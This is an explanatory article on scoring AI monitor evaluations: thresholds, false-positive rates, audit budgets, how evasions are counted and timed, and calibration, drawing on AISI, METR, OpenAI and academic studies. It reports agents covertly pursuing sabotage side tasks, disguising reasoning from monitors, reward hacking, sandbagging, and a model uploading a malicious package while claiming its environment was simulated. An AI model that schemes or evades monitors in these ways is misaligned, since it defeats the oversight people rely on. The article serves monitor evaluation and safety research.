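# Scoring monitor evasion: thresholds, audit budgets, false-positive rates and base rates

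## Monitors, suspicion scores and the four possible outcomes

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One complete run of an agent on one task is called an episode, though papers also say trajectory, transcript or trace. A monitor is a second system, usually also a language model, that reads the record of an episode and judges whether the agent misbehaved. When an agent misbehaves and the monitor raises no alarm, the agent has evaded the monitor. Researchers measure how often this happens by running the monitor on episodes in which they know the agent did something harmful and reporting the share it missed. That share depends on the agent and the monitor, but it also depends heavily on how suspicious an episode must look to trigger an alarm, and the researchers set that level themselves.

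### Agents, their reasoning and their monitors

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents, sometimes in high-stakes settings such as critical national infrastructure or finance. Developers cannot yet guarantee that these agents will always behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents in which agents did not, including one during AISI's own testing. Agents also produce far more text than people can read, so another AI usually reviews it first. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say it is common practice to use a language model as a monitor, alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring.

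A monitor's input can include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that the agent writes out before and between its actions. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The text is useful because the agent sometimes states its plan there explicitly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while hacking or sabotaging. But the chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reached its decision, and it can look harmless even when the decision was harmful.

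Monitors therefore differ in how much of the record they get. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, compared monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer), or the full record. The chain of thought alone gave significantly better results than the actions alone, and the full record generally gave the best. Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Red-Handed*, found that reading the reasoning helped when the actions revealed too little, but could make detection worse when the sabotage was obvious, because the agent's reasoning sometimes contained a misleading excuse that the monitor accepted.

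An evasion rate therefore describes an agent paired with a particular monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports its reasoning faithfully, but in French, to a monitor that can't interpret French. The monitor fails even though the report contains all the information it needs. The same agent would have a different evasion rate with a different monitor, or with the same monitor given a different view of the record.

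According to Korbak and colleagues, a flag from the monitor can lead to the agent's response being blocked, replaced with a safer action, or reviewed in more depth. Large developers stack several checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four stages, in order: probes on the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, automated investigation, and a human response. Evaluators can measure any one layer or the whole stack. The simplest case, one monitor that produces one score per episode, is enough to explain the arithmetic.

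### Why testers tell agents to misbehave

To check a monitor, testers need examples of the behaviour it should catch. Before deployment there are no real ones, as AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) points out, so developers make their own. They typically give an agent an ordinary task from a user and a harmful side task to complete without being noticed. In the study by Arnav and colleagues, the ordinary task was a coding problem. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used 1,037 episodes in which an agent did system administration while covertly pursuing one of four side tasks, including stealing credentials and compromising a firewall. Once real incidents have occurred, developers can use those too. OpenAI tests its monitors on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

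The agent is instructed to avoid notice because doing harm openly would make the test too easy. A monitor that catches every clumsy attempt may do much worse against careful ones. Korbak and colleagues observe that most of the risk might come from a human attacker or a misaligned agent trying to get past the monitor, and that evaluations might need to include such adversaries.

When testers assign the side task, they also know which episodes to label malicious. They need an independent label for each episode to count a monitor's mistakes, and for many kinds of behaviour such labels are hard to get. The label is less clear if the agent ignores or botches its side task. Guan and colleagues describe another way to label episodes, by giving the agent a coding task that is impossible to do honestly. If all the tests pass, the agent must have subverted them.

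Testers also need benign episodes, in which an agent does ordinary work with no side task, to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm over honest work. Ben-Levi and colleagues used 620 of them.

### From a score to a flag

Monitors in these tests usually return a number instead of a verdict. In Ben-Levi and colleagues' notation, the monitor *M* receives the user's task *x* and some view *T′* of the agent's record, and returns a suspicion score *s* = *M*(*x*, *T′*). Their scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a stronger case for sending the episode to a human. The score need not be a probability, so a score of 80 doesn't have to mean an 80% chance that the agent misbehaved. The testers mostly rely on the order of the scores, which should be higher for more suspicious episodes.

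The threshold turns the score into a decision. The monitor flags an episode if its score is at or above the threshold and passes it otherwise. (Ben-Levi and colleagues flag only scores strictly above theirs, which makes a difference when many episodes land exactly on the line.)

The flag depends on the score, so a monitor can miss an attack that its own written analysis describes. Ben-Levi and colleagues sorted 1,200 failures from six monitor models by cause. In 621, the monitor did not detect the malicious action at all. In 273, it described the harmful behaviour in full but then accepted a false innocent explanation, and in 34 it found only part of an attack spread over several steps. In the other 272, it identified the attack but gave the episode too low a score. Lowering the threshold would flag some of those 272 attacks without making the monitor any better at spotting attacks.

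### The four outcomes

Take an invented test with 1,000 benign episodes and 200 malicious ones, each with a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The testers set the threshold at 80. The monitor then flags 120 of the malicious episodes and 10 of the benign ones. Every episode falls into one of four boxes:

| Invented data, threshold 80 | Malicious (200) | Benign (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 caught | 10 false alarms |
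| Not flagged | 80 missed | 990 correctly passed |

Medicine uses the same table for diagnostic tests. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, compares a test's result with that of a "gold standard", a reference test that by definition makes no errors. Here, the label on each episode serves as the gold standard. Papers on monitors often use the medical names for the four boxes: true positive (caught), false negative (missed), false positive (false alarm) and true negative (correctly passed).

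Three rates come straight from the table:

- The **catch rate** is the share of malicious episodes that the monitor flags: 120 / 200 = 60%. Other names for it are true-positive rate, recall and, in medicine, sensitivity.
- The **miss rate** is the share of malicious episodes that the monitor does not flag: 80 / 200 = 40%. It always equals one minus the catch rate, and it is what people usually mean by "how often the agent evades the monitor".
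- The **false-positive rate** is the share of benign episodes that the monitor flags: 10 / 1,000 = 1%. One minus this rate, here 99%, is the true-negative rate, or specificity.

If *t* is the threshold, the catch rate is Pr(*s* ≥ *t* | malicious) and the false-positive rate is Pr(*s* ≥ *t* | benign), where the bar means "given that the episode is". Most mistakes with these rates come from forgetting the condition to the right of the bar. For example, the 80 missed episodes are 40% of the malicious episodes but less than 7% of all 1,200. A 40% miss rate means that if the agent misbehaves in the way the test made it misbehave, it has a 40% chance of going unflagged, not that it does undetected harm in 40% of its work.

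The false-positive rate is also easy to miscalculate. The monitor flagged 10 of the 1,000 benign episodes, so the rate is 1%. Dividing those 10 by the 130 flagged episodes instead gives nearly 8%, which is the share of flagged episodes that were benign. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that were malicious, here 120 / 130, or 92%. That high figure depends on one episode in six being malicious, and in real use misbehaviour is much rarer.

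### One data set, two evasion rates

The testers did not base their threshold of 80 on the data. The next table shows the results for the same 1,200 episodes and scores at five thresholds.

| Threshold (invented data) | Benign flagged, of 1,000 | False-positive rate | Malicious flagged, of 200 | Catch rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 0.4% | 90 | 45% | 55% |
| 80 | 10 | 1% | 120 | 60% | 40% |
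| 70 | 30 | 3% | 150 | 75% | 25% |
| 60 | 50 | 5% | 164 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 180 | 90% | 10% |

Suppose two researchers write up this test. One uses a threshold of 80 and reports that the agent evades the monitor 40% of the time. The other uses a threshold of 50 and reports 10%. Both figures are correct and come from the same agent actions and monitor scores, but the false-positive rate is 1% at the first threshold and 10% at the second. A reader who sees only the evasion rates might well conclude that the second researcher had a better monitor, or an agent that was worse at evading it.

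The rates move together because the scores of benign and malicious episodes overlap. Four benign episodes score 90 or more, and 20 malicious ones score below 50. We should expect the same overlap in real work, since honest system administrators and thieves both change permissions and handle credentials. No threshold separates the two groups completely, so lowering it catches more malicious episodes only by also flagging more benign ones. Habibzadeh describes the same trade-off for a blood test, where a higher cut-off means fewer false alarms but more missed patients.

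As the threshold falls, each additional malicious episode caught comes with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 catches 30 more malicious episodes and adds only 6 false alarms. Lowering it from 60 to 50 catches 16 more episodes and adds 50 false alarms.

Whether those extra false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Ben-Levi and colleagues assume that a person reviews each flagged episode. Because human time is scarce, they fix a tolerable false-positive rate first and derive the threshold from it. Other testers start from an audit budget, the share of episodes that reviewers can examine. For a company whose agents complete 100,000 benign episodes a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 1,000 unnecessary reviews daily, and a rate of 10% means 10,000. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only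 makes the system ask the agent's model for another attempt, and that attempt takes little compute. The second researcher's threshold of 50 therefore suits a different use, and readers can judge whether it suits theirs only if they know the false-positive rate.

At a threshold of 0, the miss rate is meaningless because the monitor flags all 1,200 episodes. It misses nothing, so the agent's evasion rate is 0%, but it also raises a false alarm on all 1,000 benign episodes. A program that printed "suspicious" without reading anything would do equally well. Guan and colleagues use this degenerate monitor to criticise F1, a popular single-number summary of a classifier, because F1 can be high for a monitor that flags everything if most test episodes are malicious. The false-positive rate is also misleading on its own, since a monitor that never flags anything scores a perfect 0%.

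A miss rate thus gives little information about a monitor, or about the agent that evaded it, without a false-positive rate from the same threshold. Testers should report the two rates together. Ben-Levi and colleagues do this by giving each monitor's catch rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. In the invented data, the false-positive rate is 5% at a threshold of 60, where the agent evades the monitor 18% of the time.

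## Deciding what counts as a successful evasion

At a threshold of 80, the monitor in the invented test missed 80 of 200 malicious episodes, a miss rate of 40%. To get either count, testers first have to decide which of the agent's attempts to include, whether to score single steps or whole episodes, whether a flag still counts if it comes after the harm, and which kinds of misbehaviour to average together. Different decisions can give very different evasion rates for the same agent, monitor and threshold.

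### Which attempts to count

Suppose the testers gave the agent a side task 300 times. The agent completed it in 200 attempts, which are the 200 malicious episodes used so far, and failed in the other 100. In 60 of the 80 completed attempts that the monitor missed, the agent also finished the user's task. The monitor flagged 70 of the 100 failed attempts. The testers could now report any of these evasion rates:

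| What the testers count (invented data, threshold 80) | Calculation | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged side-task completions, out of all completions | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Unflagged side-task completions, out of completions plus flagged failures | 80 / 270 | 30% |
| Unflagged side-task completions, out of all attempts | 80 / 300 | 27% |
| Unflagged completions of both tasks, out of all attempts | 60 / 300 | 20% |

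The false-positive rate is 1% in every row because the benign episodes are the same, so readers can't use it to tell which attempts the testers counted.

The 40% figure is the ordinary miss rate, which is the best measure of the monitor's own performance. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) use the miss rate for their main results in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*.

The 27% figure is the chance that an attempt ends in undetected harm, which depends on the agent's skill as well as the monitor. The agent completes the side task in 67% of attempts and the monitor misses 40% of those, and 67% × 40% is 27%. If testers report only the product, a clumsy agent can make a bad monitor look good. For example, if an agent completed 20 of 300 side tasks and the monitor missed all 20, the evasion rate would be only 7%. A more capable agent might get past the same monitor far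 more often.

To count toward the 20% figure, an agent must also do what the user asked. Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) judge agents in *SHADE-Arena*, a set of test environments for sabotage, by whether they can complete both the user's task and a harmful one without detection. One argument for this rule is that users may investigate unfinished work, so an agent that neglects the user's task is not really hidden. But an agent that steals a password still has it even if it fails the user's task, and Griffin and colleagues do not require the agent to finish that task.

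Even "all attempts" is ambiguous, because an agent given a side task may never try it. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, a research post about training monitors, describes agents that ignored or refused the instruction to sabotage. If the testers in the invented example labelled all 300 episodes malicious because of the instruction alone, the monitor would have missed 80 completions and 30 failures, for a miss rate of 110 / 300, or 37%. But some of those 30 failures might be refusals, which the monitor was right not to flag. The same post also reports that some agents with no side task tampered with tests anyway. Labelling by instruction would count a correct flag on one of those episodes as a false alarm. The researchers therefore used a language model to help relabel their episodes according to what the agent had done.

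### An incentive to fail

A less obvious flaw in counting only completed side tasks is that the testers who write the attacks want a high miss rate, and they can raise it by making the agent fail whenever it is about to be caught.

Suppose the agent recognises that 40 of the 120 flagged episodes are going badly and abandons the side task in each. The monitor still flags them because the suspicious work is already in the record, but they now count as failed attempts, so they drop out of the calculation. That leaves 160 completions, of which the monitor missed 80, and the evasion rate rises from 40% to 50%. If the agent abandoned all 120, the rate would be 80 / 80, or 100%. In both cases the rate rises even though no additional harm has gone unnoticed.

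Adding flagged failures to the denominator removes the incentive. After the agent abandons 40 side tasks, there are 160 completions and 110 flagged failures, so the rate is 80 / 270, or 30%, the same as before. Dividing by all attempts would also remove it, but would bring back the problem of the clumsy agent, because harmless failures that nobody noticed would lower the evasion rate and make the monitor look better.

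In an appendix, Griffin and colleagues compared the two counts on the same data. Their agent did cloud-infrastructure work while pursuing side tasks such as weakening security controls, and the monitor was one OpenAI had formerly used in production. For attacks produced with optimised instructions, the miss rate among completed side tasks was 6.4%, and counting flagged failures as well lowered it to 5.4%. For attacks produced by further training, the rate fell from 20.8% to 17.5%. Counting flagged failures can never raise the miss rate, because it leaves the numerator unchanged and can only increase the denominator.

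These reductions are small compared with the gap between the two kinds of attack. They are also smaller than the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval around the 20.8% runs from 12.5% to 29.6%. One reason they are small is that the agent completed about four-fifths of its side tasks, so there were few failures to add. In the invented data, by contrast, a third of the attempts fail and the rate drops by ten percentage points. Griffin and colleagues also ran a second set of tasks, on which the agent completed only about half its side tasks. The highest rate for the trained attacks on that set fell from 0.7% to 0.3%, though rates that low are based on very few misses.

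The stricter count also makes an assumption, that every flagged failure would expose the agent. A reviewer who opens such an episode might find an obvious attempt at sabotage, or only some odd commands that led nowhere. Griffin and colleagues treat the two counts as opposite extremes, with flagged failures never incriminating the agent in one and always incriminating it in the other. Reporting both would be reasonable, but it isn't always possible. For example, one of their methods started from episodes in which the side task had already succeeded, so it produced no failures to count.

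Dividing by completions can also remove a whole side task from the results. Griffin and colleagues' infrastructure tests included six side tasks, one of which was to create a hidden administrator role. The agent failed at this task in every attempt with the basic and optimised instructions, and succeeded once in 30 attempts after training. The pooled miss rates therefore come almost entirely from the other five tasks, and don't measure how well the monitor would do against an agent that could create such a role.

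### Single steps and whole episodes

Some monitors score an episode once, after the agent has finished. Others give a score after every step so that they can interrupt the agent. A monitor that scores after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in each episode, so its false-positive rate per step can be much lower than its rate per episode.

Take a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign steps. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through a benign episode of 50 steps without a false alarm is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%. The false-positive rate per episode is therefore

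1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

For the company with 100,000 benign episodes a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per episode would mean 100 unnecessary reviews a day. If the rate were 0.1% per step, with 50 steps per episode, there would be about 4,900. With 500 steps, 39% of benign episodes would contain at least one false alarm. To keep the per-episode rate at 1% over 50 steps, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of steps.

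False alarms on real steps are not independent. If an honest agent is doing something unusual, such as rotating credentials, the monitor may flag several steps in a row. The false alarms then cluster in a few episodes, and the rate per episode is lower than it would be if they were independent. With a rate of 0.1% at every step, the rate for a 50-step episode could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same episodes, to 5%, if no episode has more than one. Testers therefore have to measure the per-episode rate on whole episodes.

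*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) defines the false-alarm rate this way for a closely related problem, in which a model predicts after each of an agent's steps whether the agent's final answer will be correct. A false alarm is a successful run in which the score crosses the threshold at any step, so the researchers need to record only each run's highest score. A run with step scores of 10, 15, 85 and 20 counts as an 85, and a threshold of 80 flags it. If they averaged the scores instead, the run would score 32.5 and pass.

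The unit matters just as much for misbehaviour. Griffin and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software repository, while repeatedly describing its environment as simulated. Anthropic later ran its offline monitoring on the record. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Those are rates per action, and neither is a catch rate for episodes. In a run of 300 actions, 1% would be three flags, and a single flag may be enough to bring in a reviewer. (The same arithmetic applies to an agent that makes repeated attempts in deployment.)

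A language-model monitor can return different scores for the same text, so testers often run it several times. Griffin and colleagues count each run separately, and their miss rate is the share of all runs on completed side tasks that raised no flag. Other testers average the scores and then apply the threshold. Suppose five runs on one malicious episode give scores of 90, 90, 70, 70 and 70, and the threshold is 80. Counting the runs separately gives three-fifths of a miss, while averaging them gives a score of 78, which is a full miss. If the real system will run the monitor only once per episode, counting the runs separately gives a better estimate of how often it will miss.

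### When the flag arrives

Whether a late flag counts depends on what the monitor is for. In Griffin and colleagues' scenario, the monitor reads the record after the agent has finished and alerts a human reviewer, so every flag comes after the agent's last action. A monitor meant to block the agent has to flag it before the harm is complete. Suppose the invented monitor scored the agent step by step, and 30 of its 120 correct flags came after the agent had completed the side task. Its miss rate would still be 40% if its job were to alert reviewers, but 55% (110 of 200 episodes) if its job were to prevent the harm.

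Flags can also come too early, before the agent has done anything wrong. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on 108 harmful coding episodes and 108 matched harmless ones. One monitor, a set of 847 text-matching rules, flagged 86% of the harmful episodes. Only 23% of those detections were timely, meaning that the first flag fell on the first harmful step or within the next three. On average, the first flag came five steps before the harm began. The rules also flagged 78% of the harmless episodes, so the high catch rate mostly reflected a tendency to flag most episodes, harmful or not. A language model monitor flagged 95% of the harmful episodes and 6% of the harmless ones, and 89% of its detections were timely.

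These timing rates have a denominator problem too, because they cover only the episodes that the monitor detected. A monitor that flagged only one harmful episode in a hundred, but at the right moment, would score 100%. Multiplying the timing rate by the catch rate gives the share of all harmful episodes flagged in time, which is about 20% for the rule-based monitor and about 85% for the language model.

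In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tie the timing of a flag more closely to the course of the harm. Their episodes involve misuse by outsiders, in which either a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests or a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output. For each harmful episode, they define a "harm window" that opens at the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action and closes at the tool call that accomplishes the overall goal. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

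In one example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email asking employees for their passwords (message 14), commits to sending it (message 25), collects the passwords and logs in, and finally emails stolen financial data to the attacker (message 68). The window for a timely flag runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag on the draft is too early, because drafting the email has not yet hurt anyone, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

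Most monitors did well on split-up requests if a flag anywhere in the episode counted, but badly if the flag had to fall in the window. The table shows four ways of using the same language model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, on 1,059 harmful episodes. Pramod and colleagues set each threshold in advance on separate benign episodes, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%.

| How the monitor works | False-positive rate | Flagged at all | Too early | In the window | Too late |
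|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then scores them | 8% | 92% | 52% | 38% | 2% |
| Scores each agent message alone | 9% | 78% | 44% | 33% | 1% |
| Reads the record so far, scores the latest action | 13% | 96% | 74% | 21% | 1% |
| Reads the record so far, scores the overall intent | 8% | 94% | 89% | 4% | 1% |

The monitor that scores overall intent catches 94% of the harmful episodes by the ordinary count and 4% by the stricter one. The monitor that is given only one message at a time has the lowest catch rate by the ordinary count but the second highest by the stricter one. Pramod and colleagues' headline figures for the stricter count are higher, from 17% to 50% for these four monitors, because they choose whichever threshold gives the best timing within the 10% limit. When the malicious instructions are in a tool's output, the harm follows almost at once and the window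 is typically two messages long. In these cases, the monitor that scores the latest action flagged over 99% of episodes by the headline method, with 95% in the window.

Very few flags were late, so what the low scores mean depends on whether the early flags were mistakes. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or searching for a target's credentials, which their definition deliberately excludes. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label was a little late, and only one was plainly unfounded. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the headline scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. This suggests that many early flags were reasonable but earned no credit under the scoring rule.

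In another test, less favourable to the monitors, they edited copies of harmful episodes so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to something harmful. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign episodes, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the models tested. In these cases, the monitor would have interrupted an agent that was about to refuse.

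Subtracting the in-window rate from 100% therefore does not give an evasion rate. The monitor that scores overall intent raised its first flag in the window in only 4% of harmful episodes, but in most of the other 96% it had already flagged the agent. A system that stopped the agent at the first flag would have prevented the harm in those episodes, but it would also sometimes have stopped agents that were not going to do any harm.

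The position of the window is also uncertain. For the split-up requests, a language model chose the message at which each window opened. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same episodes and chose exactly the same message in 27. The first model found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the original 1,164 harmful episodes. Pramod and colleagues left those out of the timing results, so the table covers 1,059.

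### Pooled rates and hard cases

Testers usually try several kinds of misbehaviour and report one rate for all of them. This pooled rate is an average weighted by how many episodes of each kind the test contains, and it can hide large differences. Two of Griffin and colleagues' attack methods had similar pooled miss rates on infrastructure tasks, 20.8% and 22.7%. But when the side task was to remove a security requirement for logging in, the monitor missed none of the attacks from the first method and 74% of those from the second. When the side task was to open restricted accounts to the internet, it missed 33% from the first method and none from the second. Each of these figures comes from only 18 to 30 episodes, so the values are rough, but a difference between 0% and 74% is too large to be due to chance.

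Pooling is especially misleading when most of the test cases are easy. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied 1,095 reward hacks, in which an agent passes a task's automated check without doing the intended work. They report that about 77% of the hacks could be detected from the agent's actions alone. A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning caught the remaining 251, the hard subset, while another that could read only the actions missed them.

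With the original reasoning, Shiromani and Richter's main test monitor caught 98% of a random sample of hacks and 96% of a sample from the hard subset. On versions with the same actions but reasoning that no longer revealed the agent's intent, it caught 73% of the random sample and 4% of the hard subset. The false-positive rate was 8.4% throughout. Averaging explains most of the difference between the two drops: if 23% of the hacks lose 92 percentage points and the rest lose nothing, the pooled rate falls by only 21 points, close to the 25 observed. Someone who saw only the pooled rate would miss that the monitor now caught almost none of the hacks for which the reasoning mattered most.

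Shiromani and Richter recommend reporting the catch rate on the hard subset, but that subset depends on the monitors used to define it. When they changed the monitor that read only the actions, or the false-positive rate, the subset ranged from 9.7% to 43.7% of all hacks, though the catch rate on it always fell by at least 82 points. The definition also excludes hacks that both monitors missed, which may be the hardest of all. Catch rates on a "hard subset" are therefore difficult to compare between studies unless the studies select it in the same way.

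Splitting the results by type of misbehaviour avoids this dependence, because the types can be labelled without a monitor. In Shiromani and Richter's data, 34% of the hacks involving hollow or partial work were in the hard subset, compared with 9% of those involving tampering. With the altered reasoning, the catch rate in a random sample fell from 99% to 64% for hollow or partial work, but only from 97% to 87% for tampering. The same monitor would have had a much better pooled score on a test made up mostly of tampering.

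## Setting the threshold: fixed cut-offs, false-positive targets and audit budgets

After deciding what counts as an evasion, testers must also choose a threshold. In the invented test, the miss rate ranged from 10% to 55% depending on the threshold alone. Testers can fix a threshold in advance, accept the monitor's default verdict, or derive the threshold from the share of honest episodes they are willing to flag.

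### Fixed cut-offs and default verdicts

A fixed cut-off is the simplest method. Before the test, the testers write down, for example, that any episode scoring 80 or more counts as flagged. They need no benign episodes to do this, and nobody can change the cut-off after seeing the results. It is also the right method if a company already runs the monitor with a fixed threshold, because the test should then measure the system the company uses.

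The same score can mean different things from different monitors. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors gave the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. For one pairing of an agent with GPT-5 as the monitor, a threshold of only 0.12 produced a 5% false-positive rate. A cut-off of 0.5, which might seem natural for a probability, would have passed every episode that scored between 0.12 and 0.5 and made the monitor look worse than it was.

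A single model's scores also depend on how testers ask for them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, varied the width, fineness and position of the scale on which language models graded other models' work. These changes systematically affected the scores, and narrow or shifted ranges produced some of the largest deviations. Testers who change the scale in a monitor's prompt therefore can't assume their old cut-off still works.

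Some monitors, such as the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, are classifiers trained to label text safe or unsafe. Using their labels unchanged shows what a customer would get without any tuning. However, it gives only one combination of catch rate and false-positive rate for each model, which the developer chose for its own purposes. Two guard models will usually differ in both rates, so it may be unclear which is better.

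Pramod and colleagues got around this by setting their own threshold on the probability that each guard model assigned to "unsafe" just before it gave its verdict. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of harmful episodes in which a user had split up a harmful request, and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. When the malicious instruction came from a tool's output, the figures were 49% and 24%.

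### Calibrating on benign episodes

Testers can instead choose the false-positive rate and let the data determine the threshold. With a target of 1%, the procedure in the invented test would be:

1. Run the monitor on the 1,000 benign episodes.
2. Sort their scores from highest to lowest.
3. Find the score that only 1% of them reach. Ten of the 1,000 score 80 or more, so the threshold is 80.
4. Freeze the threshold.
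5. Run the monitor on the 200 malicious episodes and count how many reach the threshold. Here 120 do, so the catch rate is 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Testers use the malicious episodes only in the last step, so they can apply one threshold to any number of attacks and can't adjust it to make a particular attack look better or worse. Ben-Levi and colleagues express the aim as a constrained optimisation. If α is the target and *q* is the calibrated threshold, the best monitor has the highest Pr(*s* > *q* | malicious), subject to Pr(*s* > *q* | benign) ≤ α.

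A threshold that flags 1% of one set of benign episodes may flag 0.5% or 2% of the next. Careful testers therefore score a second benign set and report the false-positive rate they measure on it. Pramod and colleagues calibrated on 58 benign episodes, aiming for a 10% false-positive rate, and checked the result on another 525. One monitor, which used Qwen3.6 27B to pick out suspicious quotes and then score them, flagged only 1.3% of the second set. It caught 54% of the harmful episodes, while the best threshold within the 10% limit would have caught 86%. A reader who knew only the 10% target would have thought the monitor much weaker than it was.

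A threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. On one set of tasks, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Another set had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to support even a 10% target, so the procedure set no threshold.

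A slightly more careful version of the third step accounts for the next benign episode not being in the calibration set. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of agents that jointly probe a network. Its threshold is based on 299 benign streams of requests and a target false-positive rate α of 1%. With *n* streams sorted from lowest to highest score, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which here is ⌈300 × 0.99⌉ = 297. A new score can fall in any of 300 places: below all 299 scores, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the new stream is the same kind of traffic as the others, each place is equally likely. Three of the 300 places are above the 297th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

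That guarantee lapses if the new traffic is different, and *SwarmReconGuard* explicitly does not claim a 1% rate in production. The measured catch rate therefore depends on which benign episodes are used to set the threshold. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for hidden backdoors in short programs. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest programs written by people, the monitor caught 78% of backdoors by older models and 61% of those by Sonnet 5 itself. When they set the threshold on honest programs by Sonnet 5 instead, the same monitor caught 83% and 74% of the same backdoors, and the gap between the attackers shrank from 17 points to 9. A company planning to deploy Sonnet 5 should prefer the second pair of figures, since its monitor would mostly read Sonnet 5's honest work.

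### METR's replication and the 5% target

An early replication shows why testers moved from default verdicts to calibrated thresholds. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of whether a model can hide its reasoning from a monitor when it needs that reasoning to solve the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated part of the study that August.

The model received a difficult biology, chemistry or physics question from a question set called GPQA. It had to answer correctly while making its written reasoning look as though it was about a different subject. For example, it might write up a physics problem as a chemistry lab procedure. A monitor then read the response and judged whether it contained reasoning about another subject. According to METR, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not evade the monitors in the original study without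 a significant loss of accuracy.

METR used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o as the agent, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and the two Gemini models as monitors. To find questions that required written reasoning, METR kept only the 152 of 546 on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better when it could reason before answering.

To measure false alarms, both teams also had the agents answer with nothing to disguise. The monitors in the original study wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of these honest answers, while METR's flagged far more. Some of the mistakes came from overlap between the sciences. In one answer to a biology question, the agent mentioned two chemicals used to fix samples, and the monitor reported chemistry reasoning with 75% confidence.

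With so many false alarms, a high catch rate would have meant little. METR therefore asked each monitor for a confidence score from 0 to 1 and set each monitor's threshold to bring its false-positive rate on the honest answers as close as possible to 5%. The thresholds varied significantly between monitors, which METR took to mean that some monitors label reasoning as hidden much more readily than others. A single cut-off would have made it hard to separate this readiness from the ability to tell disguised answers from honest ones.

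After calibration, METR reached the same conclusion as the original study, that the agents could not evade even monitors weaker than themselves without losing much of their accuracy. More capable monitors did better, with an AUROC of 0.943 for o3 and 0.822 for GPT-4o mini. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random disguised answer higher than a random honest one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so the choice of 5% didn't affect these figures.

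These results are from 2025 and the models are now old. Disguising the subject of an exam answer is also very different from an agent's real work. METR reused instructions for the disguise that Emmons and colleagues had optimised for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and instructions tailored to the other models might have worked better.

Later METR tests use more realistic tasks. In *MALT* (2025), a dataset of agent runs, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. METR again reported catch rates at a false-positive rate of 5%. In its 2026 tests, METR gave agents an ordinary software task and a hidden side task, and calibrated a separate threshold for each agent-monitor pair. The monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. (METR first published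 39% and 92%, and has corrected the figures twice.) These tests use tasks too different for their results to show a trend.

METR said it chose a 5% false-positive rate for the 2026 tests because the rate is fairly low, but not so low that setting the threshold would take a very large number of benign runs. Even so, with 120 benign runs, only about six determine where the threshold falls. The 5% figure is a compromise between a realistic rate and one METR could measure, and is not based on an estimate of how many false alarms anyone could handle.

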